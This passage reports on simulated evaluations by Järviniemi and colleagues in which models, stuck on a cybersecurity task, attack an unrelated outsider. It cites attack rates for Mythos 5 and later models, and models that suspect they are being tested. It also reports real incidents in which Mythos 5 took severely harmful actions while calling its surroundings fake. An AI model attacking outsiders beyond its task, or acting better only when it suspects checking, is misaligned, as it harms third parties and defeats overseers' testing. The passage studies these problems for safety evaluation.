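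To see how models behave from a cleaner start, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios in which a cybersecurity challenge had stalled and a model could attack an unrelated outsider. Mythos 5 tried to carry out the final stage of an attack in 60 per cent of runs. Two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in 0.3 per cent and 0 per cent of runs respectively. The newer models were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test, a possibility that Mythos 5 raised in its reasoning in only 2 per cent of runs. "Don't harm outsiders" and "don't harm outsiders when someone may be checking" require the same behaviour in any test that the model recognizes, so Järviniemi and colleagues do not credit the whole improvement to better alignment.

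A model can also look worse than it is if it suspects its environment is fake. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted the final stage in 32 per cent of runs, but in 89 per cent it correctly stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. Its attacks are therefore weaker evidence of what it would do to real people. Anthropic had the same difficulty with its simulated version of the incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs, and every time it correctly treated either the whole environment or the people in it as fake.

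Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model describes its surroundings as simulated. The incidents support this advice, since Mythos 5 described its surroundings that way when they were real. OpenAI has also reported that its models' reasoning treated the situation as a simulation in 0.76 per cent of its internal, non-test traffic. These findings make it unsafe to dismiss the behaviour, but they don't show that a model would attack real people as often as simulated ones. To compare the two rates, investigators would need records of ordinary use in which models had similar opportunities, and they would have to judge the models' actions without relying on the models' accounts of what was real.
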